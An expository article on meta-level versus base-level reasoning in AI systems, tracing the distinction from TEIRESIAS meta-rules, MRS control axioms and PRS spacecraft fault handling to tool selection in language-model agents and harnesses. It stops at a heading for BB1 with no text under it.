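# Meta-level and base-level reasoning in agent architectures, from rule-based systems to tool-selecting AI agents

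## The two levels and the terms used for them

A program that solves problems both carries out steps toward an answer and decides which steps to carry out. Researchers in artificial intelligence call the first base-level work and the second meta-level work. They have built systems around this distinction since the 1970s, at first programs that reason with hand-written rules and more recently agents that run on large language models.

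Suppose an agent receives the question "By what percentage did Ghana's population grow between 2005 and 2012?" It can search a database for population figures, do a calculation, or ask the user a question, such as which population estimate to use. Choosing among these actions is meta-level work, and carrying out the chosen action (running the search, doing the division, asking the user) is base-level work. A real run would alternate between the two levels several times. The first search might return only the figure for 2012, so the agent searches again, calculates, and then makes another meta-level decision, that it has finished.

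Meta-level and base-level reasoning can fail independently. An agent working out a percentage may choose the right calculation but get the arithmetic wrong, or it may do the arithmetic correctly on a number it guessed when it should have looked it up. Someone who sees only the wrong percentage can't tell which mistake the agent made.

### Deciding and doing

Genesereth, in *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture*, a conference paper of 1983, gave a definition that still fits. Base-level actions are the ones that "when strung together achieve the program's goals". Meta-level actions are the ones that go into deciding which base-level actions to perform. He offered three illustrations:

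- A robot arm stacks blocks. Every physical movement of the arm is a base-level action, and all the planning is meta-level.
- In a database system, reading and changing records is base-level. Query optimization, which means working out an efficient way to answer a request, is meta-level.
- In a program that proves things automatically, each inference is a base-level step, and deciding the order of the inferences is meta-level.

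An action is base-level because of its place in the chain that leads to the goal, whether or not it affects anything physical. The proof program therefore has a base level just as the arm does, even though it only manipulates symbols.

Genesereth suggested picturing the levels as two separate agents. The base-level agent perceives and changes some environment. The meta-level agent operates in a larger environment that includes the base-level agent. It observes that agent, works out what it should ideally do next, and modifies it to do that. He compared the meta-level agent to the part of a computer that fetches the next instruction, except that in an AI program the fetching can be quite complex. One of his sample rules, which is close to the Ghana case, makes an advisory program exhaust its own backward chaining (reasoning from the thing to prove back to facts that would prove it) before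 it asks the user anything.

He also acknowledged that reasoning at the meta level can take at least as much computation as reasoning about the subject matter, and that even a light version adds some overhead. Good advice about control can save a great deal of running time, possibly an exponential amount, but in the worst case the program reasons carefully about its own steps and saves nothing.

### A third layer

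*Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008), a short manifesto that offered researchers a common model, adds the environment as a separate layer. The model has three levels, from bottom to top: the ground level, where the agent acts; the object level, where it reasons about what to do; and the meta level, where it reasons about that reasoning, which is called "metareasoning". Perception passes information up from the ground level to the object level, and the choice of actions passes back down. In the same way, monitoring passes information up from the object level to the meta level, and control passes back down.

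Their example of control is a planner that always has a current best plan and can improve it if it gets more time. The meta level has to judge whether the expected gain from more planning outweighs what is lost by waiting, and the agent then either plans again or acts on the plan it has. Their example of monitoring is Meta-AQUA, a program that tries to explain odd events in stories and takes no action in the world. It keeps a trace of its decisions as it reads. When an explanation fails, the trace goes to a learning component, which works out why and sets goals for what to learn next.

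"Object level" and "base level" are synonyms. Costantini, Dell'Acqua and Pereira, in *A Multi-Level Time-Committed Framework for Evolving Agents*, write "object-level (or, synonymously, base-level)". The word "object" comes from logic, where a meta-language is used to describe the sentences of another language, the object language. Cox and Raja's middle layer, the object level, is therefore the same as the base level. Costantini and colleagues also note that a meta-meta-level is possible in principle.

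Planning belongs to different levels in the two pictures, though. In Genesereth's robot arm example, planning is meta-level. In Cox and Raja's picture, it is the ordinary reasoning in the middle, and only the decision to plan more or less is meta-level. I don't think either classification is a mistake.

The levels are defined relative to a task. If the task is moving blocks, planning the moves is the meta level. If the task is producing a good plan, planning is the base level, and deciding how long to keep planning is the meta level. The term "meta-level" therefore tells the reader little unless the base level is named.

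The level of tool selection is similarly ambiguous. On a strict reading of the three layers, querying a database is an action on the environment, so choosing to do it could count as ordinary action selection. *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah, 2026) places the choice one level up. It treats breaking a question into steps and selecting tools as meta-level, and retrieving data and doing arithmetic as object-level. That seems right for the Ghana question, because looking up a population figure changes nothing important in the environment and serves as a step in the agent's thinking, which the metareasoning literature calls a computation. The classification fits less well when the tool changes the environment, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

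Meta-level reasoning can be quick and simple. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) separates what reasoning is about from how it proceeds, which can be by loose association or by formal steps. An agent that decides to identify a city, list its volleyball courts, and then count them, but has not yet done any of this, is reasoning at the meta-level even if the plan came from a quick association.

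### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model by itself keeps no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt. An agent wraps one or more of these calls in a program that acts on the output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent as a system that receives a task, keeps track of its state, observes feedback, and decides whether to continue acting, ask for information, check its progress or stop. Nearly all of those decisions are meta-level.

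A tool call is a structured request that the model produces and other software carries out. The developer first tells the model each tool's name, purpose and arguments. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model returns a request for the weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The developer's program looks up the weather and sends the result back along with the earlier conversation. The model then writes a reply or makes another request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code after the model makes the request.

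Tool calling makes part of the boundary between the levels unusually easy to see, because the model's choice of tool is a message that a developer can log, and running the tool is a separate event. But a model that works out a percentage in its own text, without calling a calculator, does base-level work that no tool call marks.

The harness is the program around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, which builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps track of state. In its glossary for Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

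Software engineers have long called the scripts that run tests on a program a test harness, and machine-learning researchers call a suite that scores models an evaluation harness. To distinguish agent harnesses from these, *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions. An agent harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools; manage what enters and leaves the model's context (the text the model can see); and have at least one control mechanism that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. It must do all this during the task, whereas an evaluation harness measures from outside. Usage still varies. Hugging Face separates the harness, in a narrow sense, from the "scaffolding" of instructions and tool descriptions, but acknowledges that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more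 useful for tracing decisions, since a tool description can affect a choice as much as the loop can.

The model and the harness each do work at both levels. At the meta-level, the model picks the search, and the harness may decide which tools are available and when the run must end. At the base level, the harness executes the search, and the model reads the figures and writes the answer. OpenAI's default lets the model decide whether to call a tool and how many to call, but a developer can require a call, force a particular function or forbid calls altogether. Some agents split the roles further, with a controller that decides what work comes next and workers that do it. Hugging Face calls these the "orchestrator" and "sub-agents".

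### Builders, and words that mislead

A builder is a system that designs, searches for or trains a solver before the solver is used. The deployed solver is the finished system that works on new problems after the builder has stopped. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), for example, the builder is a coding agent that proposes harnesses, which the search procedure then tests on evaluation tasks.

Many terms for building a system sound like terms for the levels of reasoning within it. "Meta-learning" is the most common source of confusion. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) defines a base-learner as one that works on a single task and a meta-learner as one that operates across tasks. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an inner algorithm that solves a task such as image classification, and an outer algorithm that changes the inner one to improve an outer objective, such as how fast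 the inner one learns. The outer algorithm is usually a builder, even though the survey uses the term "meta-level objective", because it improves the inner algorithm over many learning episodes and doesn't choose the next step during a new problem.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses "base optimizer" to mean the learning algorithm that produced a neural network. "Base" here refers to the system that builds another, whereas in "base learner" it refers to the system being built.

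The term "meta-agent" can refer to an agent that builds other agents or to one that supervises another agent as it runs. The meta agent in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) is a builder that programs new agents in code, drawing on an archive of earlier discoveries. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) surveys about ten systems in this line of work, two of which build a new multi-agent system for each query after it arrives. The "Meta-Agent" of Costantini and colleagues is a meta level in the full sense, because it supervises a "Base Agent" during operation and can add or remove pieces of the Base Agent's knowledge.

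### Four questions to ask of any system

Because the names are unreliable, it helps to ask the same four questions about every system: what it chooses, what information it uses to choose, when it chooses, and whose resources the choice uses.

A meta-level decision may concern which tool to use, the order of some inferences, when to stop, or the text of an entire harness. A planner that can only choose between thinking longer and acting has a meta level, and so does an agent with a long list of tools, but they face very different problems.

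The agent with the Ghana question has only the conversation so far and the descriptions of its tools as information. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model never receives a developer's implementation of a tool, only the description and whatever result comes back. If the description overstates what the database holds, the agent may well choose badly even if its reasoning is sound.

Costantini and colleagues distinguish two arrangements for when the meta level acts. It can monitor the base level continuously and intervene when needed, or control can pass to it periodically or under certain conditions, with the base level suspended until control returns. Control choices can also be made before the program runs. Genesereth observed that a programmer who has fully specified the control of a program can compile it into an ordinary one, with no meta-level processing left at run time.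 A developer who forces one particular tool call similarly fixes a single choice in advance.

Cost is the easiest of the four to overlook because it may fall on several parties. According to Anthropic, every tool call adds at least one round trip, and the user waits for it. OpenAI bills tool descriptions as input, so the developer pays even for tools the agent never uses. Asking the user which population estimate to use takes little computing but tries the user's patience. A builder's search draws on a separate budget, spent before the first question about Ghana arrives.

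## Rules that choose rules: TEIRESIAS and MRS

In the 1970s, many AI programs stored their expertise as if-then rules, which a general-purpose program called the inference engine selected and applied. MYCIN, a medical system that gave advice on infections, worked this way. To settle a question, it collected every rule that could bear on the answer and tried each one in turn. Each rule's conditions became new questions, and MYCIN collected the rules for those as well.

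Randall Davis, who worked on MYCIN at Stanford, asked what would happen to such programs as their rule collections grew. In *Meta-Rules* (1980), he used "saturation" for the point where so many rules apply to a goal that a program can't realistically try them all. If a hundred rules could each help decide the same question, the program can't choose among them by relevance alone.

Davis doubted that narrowing each rule's conditions could limit how many rules apply at once in a large system that people build up gradually. Whoever added a rule would have to compare it with all the existing ones and revise the conditions whenever the collection changed. He accepted that programs would retrieve too many rules, and he added a refinement step before running them, in which the program can drop some candidates or put them in a better order. Meta-rules guide this step. Davis implemented them in TEIRESIAS,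 a program that helps people build and maintain systems like MYCIN.

### A meta-rule at work

Davis took his published examples from a stock-market adviser, which he created by swapping words in MYCIN. The bacterium E. coli became AT&T, and an infection became an investment. One of the adviser's base-level rules, Rule 27, recommends Pacific Gas and Electric with a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies if the investment is long-term, the risk should be low, and the economy is heading for a recession.

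One of the meta-rules concerns rules of this kind. In slightly plainer words than the original, it reads:

> **If** (1) the index of leading economic indicators has risen steadily for several months, and
> (2) there are rules whose premise mentions a possible recession,
> **then** each of those rules will probably (0.7) not be useful.

The meta-rule is about whether Rule 27 is worth trying, not whether it is correct. Trying it while the indicators are rising is probably not worthwhile, because detecting a recession can take a lot of computation and a recession is unlikely at that point. Davis warned against adding "the index has not been rising" to Rule 27 as a fourth condition, because the rule would then always fail during a rise, even if a recession was coming. He compared the meta-rule to a doctor's approach to a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain. The doctor checks for appendicitis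 before acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disorder, because porphyria is unlikely at that age and takes a lot of work to diagnose.

When the adviser has to decide which stock to recommend, it goes through five steps:

1. It retrieves every base-level rule that draws a conclusion about which stock to buy.
2. It retrieves the meta-rules attached to the same goal.
3. It runs the meta-rules on the same inference engine that runs the base-level rules. If the index has been rising, it examines each candidate for a mention of recession and lowers the utility of those that have one.
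4. It deletes any candidate whose utility has fallen to −1, which means "definitely not useful", and sorts the others. One rule goes ahead of another if a meta-rule requires that order or if it has the higher utility.
5. It runs the remaining rules in their new order.

Rule 27 stays on the list because a strength of 0.7 is less than certain, but it moves toward the end. Under a second meta-rule, which affects only order, rules that mention low risk should probably (0.8) run before rules that mention high risk if the client is over 60. When several meta-rules apply to the same rules, TEIRESIAS combines their evidence by the method MYCIN used for medical evidence, so meta-rules can conflict. TEIRESIAS also infers orderings that follow from others, but it doesn't check whether the orderings contradict each other.

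How much computation reordering the rules saves depends on when the program stops. If an early rule settles the question, the program can skip the rest, and if time runs out, it will already have tried the more promising rules. A program that runs every rule regardless gains little from the new order, apart from looking more sensible to the user.

The program makes these choices while it is working on a case, and it may have to ask the user extra questions to make them. In Davis's sample session, the adviser asks how the index of leading indicators has moved. It uses the answer only to decide which rules to try first. When the user types "WHY", the adviser replies that the answer will help determine a strategy for finding the best stock, then displays the meta-rule.

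Programmers could already control the order of rules by arranging the list for each goal by hand or by assigning numerical priorities. Davis objected that these methods record the order but not the reason for it. Suppose a programmer wants one group of processes to run before another and gives them priorities of 6 and 5. If some later event lowers the first group's priority, the intended order disappears, and nothing in the program shows that anyone intended it. A meta-rule keeps the reason in one place. Because it is attached to a particular goal, it adds no work while the program pursues other goals.

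### Choosing rules by their content

The meta-rule about recessions describes the rules it applies to instead of naming Rule 27, and the program finds them by examining their code. Davis called this technique content reference. He called it "content-directed invocation" when a program uses it one step earlier, to retrieve the candidate rules. MYCIN's developers had already replaced its hand-built lists of rules for each goal with a simple version of this.

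With content reference, nobody has to update anything else after editing a rule, because the program examines the edited rule itself the next time it needs to choose. If the control rules instead refer to other rules by name, a person has to check whether each control rule should still include the edited one. If each rule carries descriptive labels, the person has to update the labels and may forget to.

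TEIRESIAS can do this because its rules are pieces of Lisp code in a regular format. Each function that can appear in a condition has a template showing the order of its arguments. The template for SAME, for example, puts the attribute third. To check whether a rule mentions a recession, the program uses the templates to locate the attributes in the rule's conditions and compares each one with the attribute for a coming recession.

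Sometimes the program has to infer what a rule is about. Rule 42 recommends shares in Wendy's, the restaurant chain, for a short-term investment in a small food-service company, but it does not mention risk. TEIRESIAS therefore applies its ordinary investment rules to Rule 42. Food-service companies depend on minimum-wage workers, which makes them sensitive to inflation, and on foodstuffs, whose prices fluctuate widely. Both facts suggest high risk, while a stable dividend is evidence against it. On balance TEIRESIAS classes Rule 42 as a high-risk rule, and for a client over 60 it places the rule after the low-risk ones. The adviser thus uses its knowledge about assessing investments to help choose among its own rules as well.

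Knowledge of the subject can be very hard to distinguish from knowledge of control. *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference* (van Harmelen, 1989), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, illustrates this with two pieces of advice. "Use inexpensive blood tests before expensive ones" is medical knowledge because it is about blood tests, whereas "Use rules that mention inexpensive blood tests before rules that mention expensive ones" is control knowledge because it is about rules. By this criterion, Davis's meta-rule for older clients is control knowledge, even though writing it required knowledge of investing.

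Content reference had limits in TEIRESIAS. The matching function couldn't distinguish a rule that requires high risk from one that excludes it. Some useful facts, such as how recently someone changed a rule, didn't appear in the rule's code. Inference like that for Rule 42 could also be slow, since the program might have to run several rules to classify one candidate. Davis proposed doing most of this work between sessions. The program would find all the rules that fit each description and replace the description with a list of them. Sessions would then run at the speed of reference by name, and people could still write and edit the meta-rules as descriptions.

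### A solution looking for a problem

Davis acknowledged that he had little evidence that meta-rules improved performance. MYCIN was still small enough to try all its relevant rules, so the mechanism was somewhat like "a solution looking for a problem". MYCIN's developers also cared more about getting the right diagnosis than about getting it quickly. They fully specified only about a dozen meta-rules, and Davis had no experience to report with a system that needed them. TEIRESIAS also allowed meta-rules about meta-rules, with no limit on the number of levels, but the team found no examples above the first level, though it hadn't looked very hard.

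His argument for choosing carefully therefore drew on other programs. David Wilkins's chess program used knowledge of the game to plan and found moves as many as 19 plies deep (a ply is one player's move) while examining only 109 positions. Wilkins estimated that the best search-based programs of the time would have needed about 10¹⁴ positions to find the same move. This is good evidence that knowledge can replace a lot of search, but Wilkins's program didn't use meta-rules.

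Davis also described problems where searching faster cannot make up for choosing badly. Given the rule "if X is human, X's mother is human" and the fact that John is human, a program can draw new conclusions forever. A step limit would stop it, but would also prevent it from reaching any ancestor beyond the limit. Another problem is that a robot may be unable to undo a bad move.

Davis and Buchanan's *Meta-Level Knowledge* lists three kinds of knowledge, besides meta-rules, that TEIRESIAS had about its own knowledge: descriptions of data structures, the function templates, and "rule models", which summarize what rules on a given topic usually contain. In one example, an expert adds a rule that mentions a client's tax bracket and how closely they follow the market. TEIRESIAS points out that most such rules also mention the client's investment experience, and offers to write the missing condition.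 Rule models help a person build the solver, whereas meta-rules guide the solver through a particular case.

### The scheduler loop

Davis's meta-rules adjust one step in an otherwise fixed control procedure. Genesereth gave the meta level a much larger role. Before each base-level step, the program must prove from control rules written in logic that it should take that step. He and his colleagues at Stanford developed this approach with MRS, a general system for representing knowledge. Van Harmelen treats the program's scheduler and its control rules as a separate system, MLA, written in MRS.

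The scheduler is a short Lisp program that repeats four steps:

1. Advance the clock by one.
2. Find a task that the control rules prove to be "recommended".
3. Run that task at the base level.
4. Record that the task has been executed.

A task is a single occurrence of an action, so printing the same file twice counts as two tasks. The scheduler contains no strategy of its own. It consults the meta level only in the second step, so a control rule has an effect only if it helps prove that some task is recommended.

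These proofs depend on accurate information about the base level, and Genesereth suggested three ways to obtain it. The meta level can predict each action's effects from a model, or it can inspect the base level when it needs a fact. Alternatively, the base-level actions can update the meta level's records as they run.

### Applicable, preferred, recommended

Genesereth called his control rules axioms. Some of them define which tasks are "applicable", meaning that the program could sensibly do them now. Suppose the program is trying to prove *q*. If it has a rule that *p* implies *q*, a backward-chaining step, which adds *p* as a new goal, is applicable. If the user could be expected to know whether *q* is true, asking the user is applicable too.

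Other axioms define when one task is "preferred" to another. A single axiom then connects the three terms:

> If task *k* is applicable, and no applicable task is preferred to *k*, then *k* is recommended.

One of these preferences is Genesereth's axiom about questions to the user, which makes any task that adds a goal preferred to any task that asks the user something. Suppose an advisory program must determine whether an investment is long-term. It has a rule that retirement savings are long-term, but it could also ask the client. Both tasks are applicable, and without the preference both would be recommended. The scheduler could then run either one, since Genesereth treats recommended tasks as equally good. The preference prevents the program from proving that asking is recommended, so it adds "the money is for retirement" as a new goal and records that it has done so. It then tries any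 rules that bear on the new goal, and asks the client only when there is no backward chaining left to do.

For this to work, the program must stop counting a task as applicable once it has run. Otherwise the finished chaining task would block the question forever. Genesereth's printed version of the connecting axiom lacks this condition, although a simpler set of his axioms includes a similar one. He described his examples as suggestive and incomplete.

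The preference depends only on each task's type, so the program will chain through a thousand rules before it asks a question that the client could answer in two seconds. A programmer could add axioms for such cases, but would have to anticipate them.

Changing the search strategy takes very little. Genesereth gives the original goal a depth of 0 and each subgoal a depth one greater than that of the goal it serves. For two tasks *k₁* and *k₂* that would each add a goal, the alternatives are:

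- **Depth-first:** if the goal of *k₁* is deeper than the goal of *k₂*, then *k₁* is preferred to *k₂*.
- **Breadth-first:** if the goal of *k₁* is deeper than the goal of *k₂*, then *k₂* is preferred to *k₁*.

With the depth-first axiom, the program follows one line of reasoning as far as it can before it tries another. With the breadth-first axiom, it handles all the goals at one depth before going deeper. The two axioms differ only in the order of *k₁* and *k₂* at the end, and the programmer can switch between them without changing the scheduler or the rules about the subject matter.

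Programmers can also choose how much control to specify. They might start with a program that searches widely and add axioms, such as one that prefers rules of greater certainty, until very little search remains. The axioms can even fix every step, as in conventional programming. Genesereth rewrote a short procedure for stacking three blocks this way, and the result was longer than the original because it had to state the order of steps, which ordinary code leaves implicit. Alternatively, the programmer can supply only a goal and have the program plan how to reach it.

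The MRS manual described the system as completely modifiable, but van Harmelen objected that its procedures for storing and deducing facts were written in Lisp. Users who wanted to change them had to modify the implementation and couldn't do so in the logic MRS provided for representing knowledge.

### When deciding costs more than it saves

A program that must prove which step to take before each one may lose more time than it gains. Genesereth acknowledged this risk, and van Harmelen analyzed it with a simple model based on earlier work by Rosenschein and Singh.

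Suppose a program has two methods for solving a problem. Method 1 succeeds with probability *p₁* and costs *c₁*, and method 2 succeeds with probability *p₂* and costs *c₂*. If the program tries method 1 first and falls back on method 2, the expected cost is:

> *c₁* + (1 − *p₁*) × *c₂*

So the program should start with the method that has the higher ratio of success probability to computation required. Say method 1 succeeds half the time and takes 10 units of computation, and method 2 succeeds 60 percent of the time and takes 30. Starting with method 1 takes 25 units on average and starting with method 2 takes 34, so method 1 should go first even though it is less likely to succeed.

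A program that chose the order at random would spend 29.5 units on average, so even perfect advice saves only 4.5 units. If the meta level spends more than that on working out the best order, the program would have done better to guess. Real advice is also sometimes wrong. If the meta level picks the better order with probability *q* and spends *m* units on the decision, the expected saving is:

> (2*q* − 1) × *D* / 2 − *m*

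Here *D* is the difference in work between the two orders, which is 9 units in the example. If the advice is right three times out of four, the saving falls to 2.25 units, before subtracting the work of making the decision.

More meta-level reasoning usually gives better advice, but with diminishing returns. Under that assumption, van Harmelen showed that the saving rises to a maximum as the meta level does more work, then falls and eventually becomes a loss. When the choice between methods is harder, the best amount of meta-level work is larger and the saving is smaller. The saving also shrinks if the designer has already put the methods in a sensible fixed order. He added that very simple problems make poor demonstrations of meta-level reasoning, because almost any serious meta-level effort on them is already too much.

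Van Harmelen then measured the overhead in practice by comparing three interpreters for Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The first was Prolog's own, with its control strategy built in. The second was a Prolog program of three clauses that spelled out the same strategy. The third also spelled out the strategy, but it used a separate notation for the base-level program and had to handle that program's variables itself. He favored designs with separate notations for other reasons, so the extra overhead mattered to his own proposals.

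All three interpreters followed the same search order on the same tasks, so any extra work in the second and third was overhead, with no savings from a better strategy to offset it. Van Harmelen concluded that this overhead was significant and often larger than earlier publications had acknowledged. His main measure, the number of logical inferences in a successful proof, probably understated the third interpreter's overhead because it left out variable matching.

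As he pointed out, the experiment doesn't show that explicit control is wasteful, because it prevented the meta-level interpreters from switching to a better strategy, the only thing that could justify their extra computation. PRESS, an algebra program that van Harmelen also describes, shows how large the benefit can be when the meta-level problem is easier than the base-level one. PRESS reasons about features of an equation, such as how many times the unknown appears. If the unknown appears exactly once, PRESS locates it and isolates it on one side. There are far fewer options at this level than there are possible algebraic steps, and most wrong choices fail quickly.

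### Compiling the control rules

Genesereth's solution to the overhead was to compile fully specified control into an ordinary program, so that control decisions are made once, before the program receives a problem, instead of at each step.

A compiler can also leave a few decisions open. Genesereth's example is a graphics program with commands to draw, rotate and pan (move the view across) an object. The commands are compiled, but each contains a hook that calls the meta level to find the right routine for the object. For drawing a square, the meta level finds a routine written for squares. For rotating one, it finds a routine for polygons in general, using another axiom that squares are polygons. These calls take less computation than the full scheduler because they rely on the assumption that only one routine is relevant, so there are no candidates to compare. Programmers can remove a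 hook wherever they don't need the flexibility.

Compilation works only for decisions that don't depend on information that arrives later. Davis's adviser can identify in advance which of its rules mention a recession, but it can't determine whether the index is rising until someone consults it. Van Harmelen examined partial evaluation, the main technique in the literature for this kind of compiling, which performs in advance the parts of a computation that don't depend on missing data. He found it useful but saw serious problems, because the base-level program may change while it runs and too little is often known beforehand for the technique to achieve much. He proposed two other ways to reduce the overhead.

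Genesereth's answer required a compiler that didn't yet exist in 1983. He wrote that the most important task for further research was to build a program that could translate arbitrary control axioms into reasonable Lisp code.

### DART and other systems built with MRS

DART, a program that diagnoses faults in computer hardware, best illustrates the method. According to Genesereth, its developers first wrote down facts about digital electronics, such as how an AND gate behaves, and described the parts and connections of the circuit to be diagnosed. They then applied a general inference procedure to these facts to generate tests for the circuit. They added control axioms to make the program more efficient. Finally, they compiled many of the axioms into the inference procedure, partly by hand.

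DART's developers therefore had an explicit meta level while working out how to control the program, then removed much of it. Genesereth gives no before-and-after running times, so it isn't clear how much the axioms or the compiling improved DART's efficiency.

Other programmers used MRS to build a calculus program, a simulator for digital hardware, a small tax adviser, and a version of NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN that both diagnosed infectious diseases and taught diagnosis. Genesereth concluded from these projects that meta-level architecture made programs more aesthetic, simpler to build and easier to modify. People had to write the control knowledge by hand, as axioms in MRS and as meta-rules in TEIRESIAS, whereas Soar, a later architecture, could learn some of its rules from experience.

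## Control decisions inside a running agent: PRS and Soar

The problems given to TEIRESIAS and MRS mostly stayed the same while the program worked on them, so a slow decision about which rule to try wasted computing time but did no other harm. A slow decision can do more harm in a robot or spacecraft controller, because a valve may fail while the program is still deciding what to do about an earlier fault.

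Most planning programs of the time worked out a complete sequence of actions before starting the first one. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) objected that much of the information a plan needs arrives only during execution. Someone driving to the airport, for example, chooses a lane only after seeing the road. They also objected that these programs took as long as they needed to plan, however urgent the situation. As an alternative, they developed the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) at SRI International. PRS begins to act on a partial plan, fills in the details as it goes, and can drop one task for another.

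### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

PRS keeps four kinds of information:

- **Beliefs** are the facts that the system currently holds to be true. A user supplies some of them, such as how a set of tanks is connected, and others come from sensors or from the system's own conclusions.
- **Goals** are behaviors that the system should bring about, such as closing a valve, testing whether it is closed, or keeping some condition true.
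- **Plans** are procedures that people have written in advance. Each has an invocation condition, which specifies when the plan is useful, and a body, which sets out the subgoals to achieve. The developers called them "knowledge areas".
- **Intentions** are the plans that the system has chosen to carry out, now or later. Some may be suspended, and some may have to wait until others finish.

A plan's body consists mainly of subgoals, so it leaves open how to achieve each one. A robot's plan for reaching another room might be to work out a route, leave the current room and follow the route. PRS looks for a way to leave the room only when it reaches that subgoal, and by then it may have detected that something is blocking the door.

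The library also contains meta-level plans, which have the same format as the other plans but deal with PRS's own beliefs, goals and intentions. PRS might invoke a meta-level plan when several plans are applicable at once, and one of its steps might put one intention ahead of another.

### One cycle of the interpreter

A program called the interpreter matches plans to beliefs and goals, and runs them. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, describe its cycle, which in simplified form has five steps:

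1. Take in new facts, messages and goals, and find every plan whose invocation condition they satisfy.
2. Record the list of applicable plans as a new belief.
3. Check whether this belief triggers any meta-level plans.
4. If it does, replace the list with those meta-level plans and check again, until nothing new is triggered.
5. Pick one plan at random from the last list, make it an intention, and carry out one step of an intention that is ready to run.

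Suppose two ordinary plans apply, and the library has one meta-level plan for choosing between plans. The presence of both ordinary plans on the list triggers the meta-level plan, which replaces them there. The random choice in the last step then selects the meta-level plan because it is the only candidate. When it runs, it places the two ordinary plans among the intentions in whatever order it determines is best.

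If several meta-level plans apply, a further meta-level plan can choose among them. If none applies, the interpreter picks one of the ordinary plans at random. PRS can therefore continue without control knowledge, and a programmer can improve its choices by adding plans to the library, without changing the interpreter.

### A jammed pressure sensor

The developers tried PRS on faults in the space shuttle's Reaction Control System, a set of small thrusters that control which way the shuttle points. Helium pushes propellant out of the tanks toward the thrusters, and regulators keep the pressure in those tanks at about 245 pounds per square inch (psi).

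Georgeff and Ingrand's *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes two copies of PRS that run at the same time and exchange messages. The malfunction agent follows the fault-handling procedures in the space shuttle's manuals. The sensor agent reads the instruments, checks them for faults and sends the pressure values to the malfunction agent.

In one test case, a pressure sensor on a tank jams at 170 psi while the real pressure remains at 245. The low reading sets off an alarm, and the malfunction agent asks the sensor agent for the pressure to check that the alarm is genuine. The sensor agent has meanwhile detected that the tank's two sensors disagree, so two of its plans are applicable:

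- Answer the request by averaging the two sensors, which gives a false pressure of 207 psi.
- Find out which sensor is faulty.

More than one plan is now applicable, which triggers a meta-level plan called Meta Selector. It puts plans that the programmers labeled "safety handlers" ahead of all others. The sensor check is a safety handler, so it runs first. The sensor agent waits a few seconds in case the mismatch is temporary, then identifies the jammed sensor by its abnormal reading. It then ignores that sensor and answers the request with a reading of 245 psi. The malfunction agent concludes that the alarm was false.

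Meta Selector makes this choice during the fault, and running it takes time that the agent also needs for checking the sensors. It has little information to work with because it looks only at the labels. Davis had warned that people forget to update labels, and if a programmer had forgotten to label the sensor check, Meta Selector would have had no reason to put it first. *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, by Georgeff and Ingrand, calls this way of choosing "quite a weak form of planning". Georgeff and Ingrand found it interesting how little planning the system needed when it had a rich set of ready-made procedures. The shuttle's manuals already contained most of the expertise, so the meta level mainly had to put the procedures in the right order.

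These tests ran on a simulator that the developers built, not on a shuttle. Georgeff and Lansky also used PRS to control Flakey, a mobile robot at SRI, in the role of an astronaut's assistant. Flakey planned a route to another room and travelled there through real hallways, avoiding obstacles. When a person typing at a keyboard simulated a jet malfunction, Flakey interrupted its errand to diagnose the fault, because meta-level plans gave the fault priority.

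### How PRS keeps its reaction time bounded

Reaction time is how long the system takes to notice an event. Response time also includes deciding what to do and doing it. PRS guarantees a limit on reaction time, as long as events don't arrive too quickly.

The guarantee depends on keeping each step short. The interpreter looks for new events after every primitive action, which is an action PRS performs directly without breaking it into subgoals. It finds applicable plans only by comparing their conditions with stored beliefs and goals, because trying to prove that a condition holds could take arbitrarily long. If the system needs a long proof, a meta-level plan carries it out in small steps. Meta-level plans run on the same interpreter as ordinary ones, so new events can interrupt them too.

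Ingrand and Georgeff derive the limit from three quantities:

- *p* is the longest time that any primitive action takes.
- *t* is the longest time the interpreter takes to find the plans that apply to one event.
- *n* is the largest number of events that can arrive per second.

In the worst case, an event arrives just as the longest action starts. The system has to finish that action and then process every event that has arrived in the meantime. If the total delay is *R* seconds, up to *nR* events arrive during it, and processing them takes *nRt* seconds. Therefore:

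> *R* = *p* + *nRt*, which gives *R* = *p* / (1 − *nt*)

If the longest action takes 0.1 seconds and each event takes 0.01 seconds to process, PRS detects every event within 0.125 seconds when 20 events arrive per second. At 90 events per second, the maximum delay rises to one second. At 100, the delay has no upper limit because events arrive as fast as PRS can process them.

Ingrand and Georgeff measured PRS's delays in a six-minute test with three kinds of fault: a failed sensor, a failed regulator and a leak. PRS usually detected an event within a few sixtieths of a second and always within one second. It also never took more than a second to work out which plans applied.

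Noticing a fault quickly helps little if the system then deliberates too long. Ingrand and Georgeff acknowledged they could not bound response time in general. They suggested that programmers either use only decision procedures that finish within a fixed time, or write a meta-level plan that can interrupt other deliberation and act on its results so far.

PRS also limits how often it deliberates. Once it has chosen a plan for a goal, it normally keeps to that plan even if a better one becomes available. If the plan fails, PRS tries each of the other applicable plans once, then drops the goal. Meta-level plans can override these defaults, and the programmer sets the conditions under which they run. If those conditions often hold, the agent is cautious and spends more time choosing its actions. If they rarely hold, the agent is bold and acts quickly.

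### BB1: a separate workspace for control

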